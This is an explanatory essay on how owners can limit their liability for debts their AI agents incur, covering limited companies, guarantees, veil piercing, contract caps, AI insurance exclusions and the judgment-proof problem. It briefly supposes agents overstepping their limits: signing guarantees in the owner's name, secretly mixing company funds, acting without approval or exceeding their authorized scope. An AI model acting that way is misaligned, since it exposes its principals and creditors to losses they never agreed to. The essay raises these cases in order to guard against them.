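A limited company can limit what creditors collect from the owner on many types of debt at once. The owner forms a company, such as a US limited liability company (LLC), puts $10,000 into it and has the agent sign contracts in the company's name. The company is then the agent's principal. If the agent signs for more than the company can pay, the creditors can take everything the company has, but they normally can't collect the rest from the owner, who loses only the $10,000.

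The company needs its own bank account, cards, cloud account and email address. If the agent orders through the owner's personal account, the supplier may reasonably believe that the owner is the customer. An owner with several agents may also want several companies, because otherwise creditors of one agent can take the money meant for the others. But each company costs money to maintain. California, for example, charges most LLCs at least $800 a year in tax, which is a lot for an agent with a budget of $1,000.

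Moving money out of the company after a large debt appears doesn't help the owner, because courts can reverse transfers that leave a company unable to pay its creditors.

### How limited liability fails

**Personal guarantees.** A guarantee is a promise to pay someone else's debt. Banks, landlords and suppliers often ask the owner of a small company for one, and many business credit cards make the owner personally liable. If Andon Labs had formed a separate company to rent Andon Market, the landlord would probably have asked Andon Labs to guarantee the $270,000 of rent.

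Guarantees generally have to be in writing, but US law accepts electronic signatures. An agent that can sign documents in the owner's name might therefore commit the owner to a guarantee in a credit application. The owner should let the agent sign only for the company and tell regular suppliers about this limit.

An owner who undercapitalizes a company, giving it far too little money for the business it does, is more likely to face personal claims. US courts sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The courts consider how much money the company had, whether the owner mixed that money with their own, and whether the owner used the company to deceive creditors.

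Creditors who signed a contract with a company can also collect from its owner in some cases. In *Kinney Shoe v. Polan* (1991), a federal appeals court held Polan personally liable for $166,400 of unpaid rent. He had formed a company to rent a building, but he put no money into the company and never held the usual company meetings.

Courts don't always pierce the veil just because a company has little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies with the same owner, each of which had only two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. The state's highest court held that thin capital and minimal insurance alone didn't make the owner liable.

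An AI agent could weaken the legal separation between companies by mixing their funds without anyone noticing. Suppose it manages the accounts of three companies with the same owner and covers shortfalls in one with cash from another. A creditor could later use those transfers as evidence that the companies weren't really separate. The agent should be able to make such transfers only if someone records them as loans.

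Limited liability protects an owner from the company's debts but not from claims over the owner's own wrongdoing. If the owner sets up an agent carelessly and it injures someone, the injured person may be able to sue the owner directly. In the UK, a court can also order directors of an insolvent company to contribute to its assets if they kept it trading after they should have known it couldn't be saved. A director who lets an agent keep placing orders at that stage risks having to contribute.

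### Caps written into contracts

A contract can cap the total one side will owe the other, for example at $20,000. The other side then bears any loss above the cap.

If the street fair's terms had capped the shop's indemnity at $20,000, the shop would have owed the organizer that amount instead of $380,000 after the accident with the falling shelf, and the organizer or its insurer would have borne the other $360,000. But the cap binds only those who agreed to it, so the injured visitor could still sue the shop directly for the full amount.

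Standard terms often cap the supplier's liability but not the customer's. Even a cap that covers both sides may exclude unpaid invoices and indemnities, which are the debts an agent is most likely to create. Courts generally refuse to apply a cap to deliberate harm or, in many US states, to gross negligence.

Each cap applies to one contract, so ten contracts with a $20,000 cap in each still expose the principal to $200,000.

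### A $50,000 contract and a company with $10,000

Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into a company, and the company's AI agent orders a $50,000 advertising campaign, to be paid for afterwards. The ad agency runs the campaign, but the ads bring in no sales. The company has no other debts or assets, and the owner has enough money to honor a guarantee.

| Terms | Agency gets from the company | Agency gets from the owner | Agency's shortfall | Owner's total loss |
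|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Full guarantee | $10,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| $20,000 cap, with a guarantee | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The owner's total includes the $10,000 already in the company. With a full guarantee, the owner loses as much as if the company didn't exist.

In the third row, the contract caps everything the agency can collect at $20,000, including the price of the campaign, and the owner guarantees that amount. If the guarantee were limited to $20,000 but the contract had no cap, the agency could take $10,000 from the company and another $20,000 from the owner, who would lose $30,000 in total rather than $20,000.

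If the company also owed $50,000 to a printer, and neither creditor had a guarantee or security, they would normally share the $10,000 equally. The agency would get only $5,000, but the owner's loss would stay the same.

An advertising agency is unlikely to accept a $20,000 cap on what it can collect for a $50,000 job if it has to finish the work anyway. It might accept if it could stop work whenever the company owed it $20,000. That would also keep the owner's AI agent from running up the full $50,000 debt.

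### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay part of the principal's debt, but it doesn't limit what creditors can collect. The insurer pays for a covered loss up to the policy's limit. The principal still owes the deductible, anything the policy excludes and anything above the limit. If a policy with a $1 million limit applies to a $1.3 million claim, the principal must pay at least $300,000.

A company's ordinary insurance may not cover what its agent does. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) explains that older policies often covered AI losses only because they did not exclude them. Insurers had taken on hacking losses in the same way about twenty years earlier, then excluded them from general policies and sold separate cyber insurance. Lyons argues that the same is happening with AI, but faster. Insurers are cautious partly because one faulty AI system can cause thousands of similar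 claims at once.

In November 2025 the large US insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking state regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the Financial Times. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI would probably increase.

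In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover a business if, for example, a customer slips on its floor. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and WR Berkley had all filed to use these forms or their own versions. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states.

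A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. A principal can find out only by checking its own policy, which is especially important before it lets an agent accept indemnities. If an agent had written the instructions for assembling the shelf that fell at the street fair, an insurer whose policy contained this exclusion might refuse to pay. The exclusion doesn't affect an unwanted $50,000 order, because general liability insurance doesn't cover ordinary purchase debts.

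Cyber insurance has a different gap because most policies pay only after a security event, such as unauthorized access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An agent can lose money while using access its principal deliberately gave it. Insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, but some may decide that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed.

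Policies written for AI agents fill some of these gaps. Fortune (2025) reported that a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) would combine liability cover with safety standards and audits. A policy from the insurer Cowbell, on sale to US businesses from January 1, 2027, comes closer to the debts an agent can run up. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists what it may cover:

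- money lost and not recovered after an agent was manipulated, acted without approval or got past a failed control
- unauthorized AI usage charges, for example when an agent gets stuck in a loop or a spending limit fails
- AI usage charges from thieves who use stolen keys
- some claims by other people, including for injury and property damage

The small agency that owed AWS $14,000 after thieves used its keys is a clear example of the third type. The DN42 operator's bill is a less certain example because it was mostly for servers and data rather than AI usage.

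The policy pays only after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorized scope or acting without required approval. A principal that never set a limit or required approval would find it harder to show that its agent had done either. A loss on a trade the agent was allowed to make may not count as an incident.

Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes an example from the insurer in which an agent misreads approval statuses and pays some suppliers twice, and one of those suppliers goes bankrupt before returning the money. Bacudo also reports that Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. State guarantee funds generally don't pay claims on such policies if the insurer fails.

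Insurance for AI agents is still at an early stage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) conclude that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced and that existing coverage is "not fit for purpose". They think policies with limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Trout works for AIUC and several coauthors work for other insurers, so they have an interest in this market growing.

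### The judgment-proof problem

An owner who limits what creditors can collect to $10,000 is safer, but the advertising agency may lose $40,000. The owner also has less reason to prevent such losses. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that "judgment-proof" people, who can't pay for all the harm they might cause, tend to take too little care because part of the benefit of being careful goes to others.

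For example, suppose a company's agent has a 5 percent chance of causing $200,000 of harm to strangers this year, and a $4,000 safety review would reduce that chance to 1 percent. The review is worth doing because it lowers the expected harm from $10,000 to $2,000. But if the company has only $10,000 and no insurance, the review lowers its own expected loss only from $500 to $100. The company would spend $4,000 to save $400, so it will skip the review if it considers only its own costs.

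If a company had to pay for any harm it caused, the review would pay for itself only with at least $100,000 at stake. If the law made the company pay only when it had been careless, and the review counted as sufficient care, the threshold would fall to $80,000, because the review would remove the company's whole 5 percent risk of having to pay instead of four fifths of it.

Shavell also found that judgment-proof parties engage in too much risky activity, even when they take reasonable care. For example, an owner might run ten agents through ten thinly funded companies, but only two agents if the owner were liable for all the harm the agents caused.

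Creditors who know that they are dealing with a company that has $10,000 can protect themselves. If 1 in 20 such companies fails to pay and the advertising agency recovers only $10,000 from each, it can still average $50,000 per job by charging

(50,000 − 0.05 × 10,000) / 0.95 = $52,105

The owner then pays a higher price in exchange for limited recourse. The agency could also ask for $40,000 in advance. The company couldn't pay that, so requiring the deposit would prevent the debt.

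This works only if the creditor knows about the limit and has time to act on it. A painter who takes a job from an agent by phone may not ask how much money the company has. The visitor under the shelf has no chance before the accident to charge the shop a higher price or demand a deposit, so limited liability can mean less compensation for such strangers.

The law could require more capital or insurance from companies that use agents for risky work. If the company in the example had to put up $100,000 of its own money, it would have enough to lose that it would pay for the review. But the same rule would shut out a hobbyist whose agent sells stickers and could hardly hurt anyone.

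Compulsory insurance would be easier for small companies to afford. An insurer that only wanted to break even could charge $2,000 for $200,000 of cover if the company did the safety review, and $10,000 if it didn't. The company would save $8,000 in premiums by spending $4,000 on the review. In a 2005 paper on compulsory insurance and minimum assets, Shavell pointed out that this incentive exists only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. If it can't, it has to charge every company the same, and an insured company gains nothing from the review.

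Insurers can observe some of this. Bacudo reports that Cowbell considers how a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for this approach over excluding AI from policies.

The required cover also has to be large enough. The taxi company in *Walkovszky* had all the insurance that New York law required, but the pedestrian was suing for $500,000 and the policy covered $10,000.
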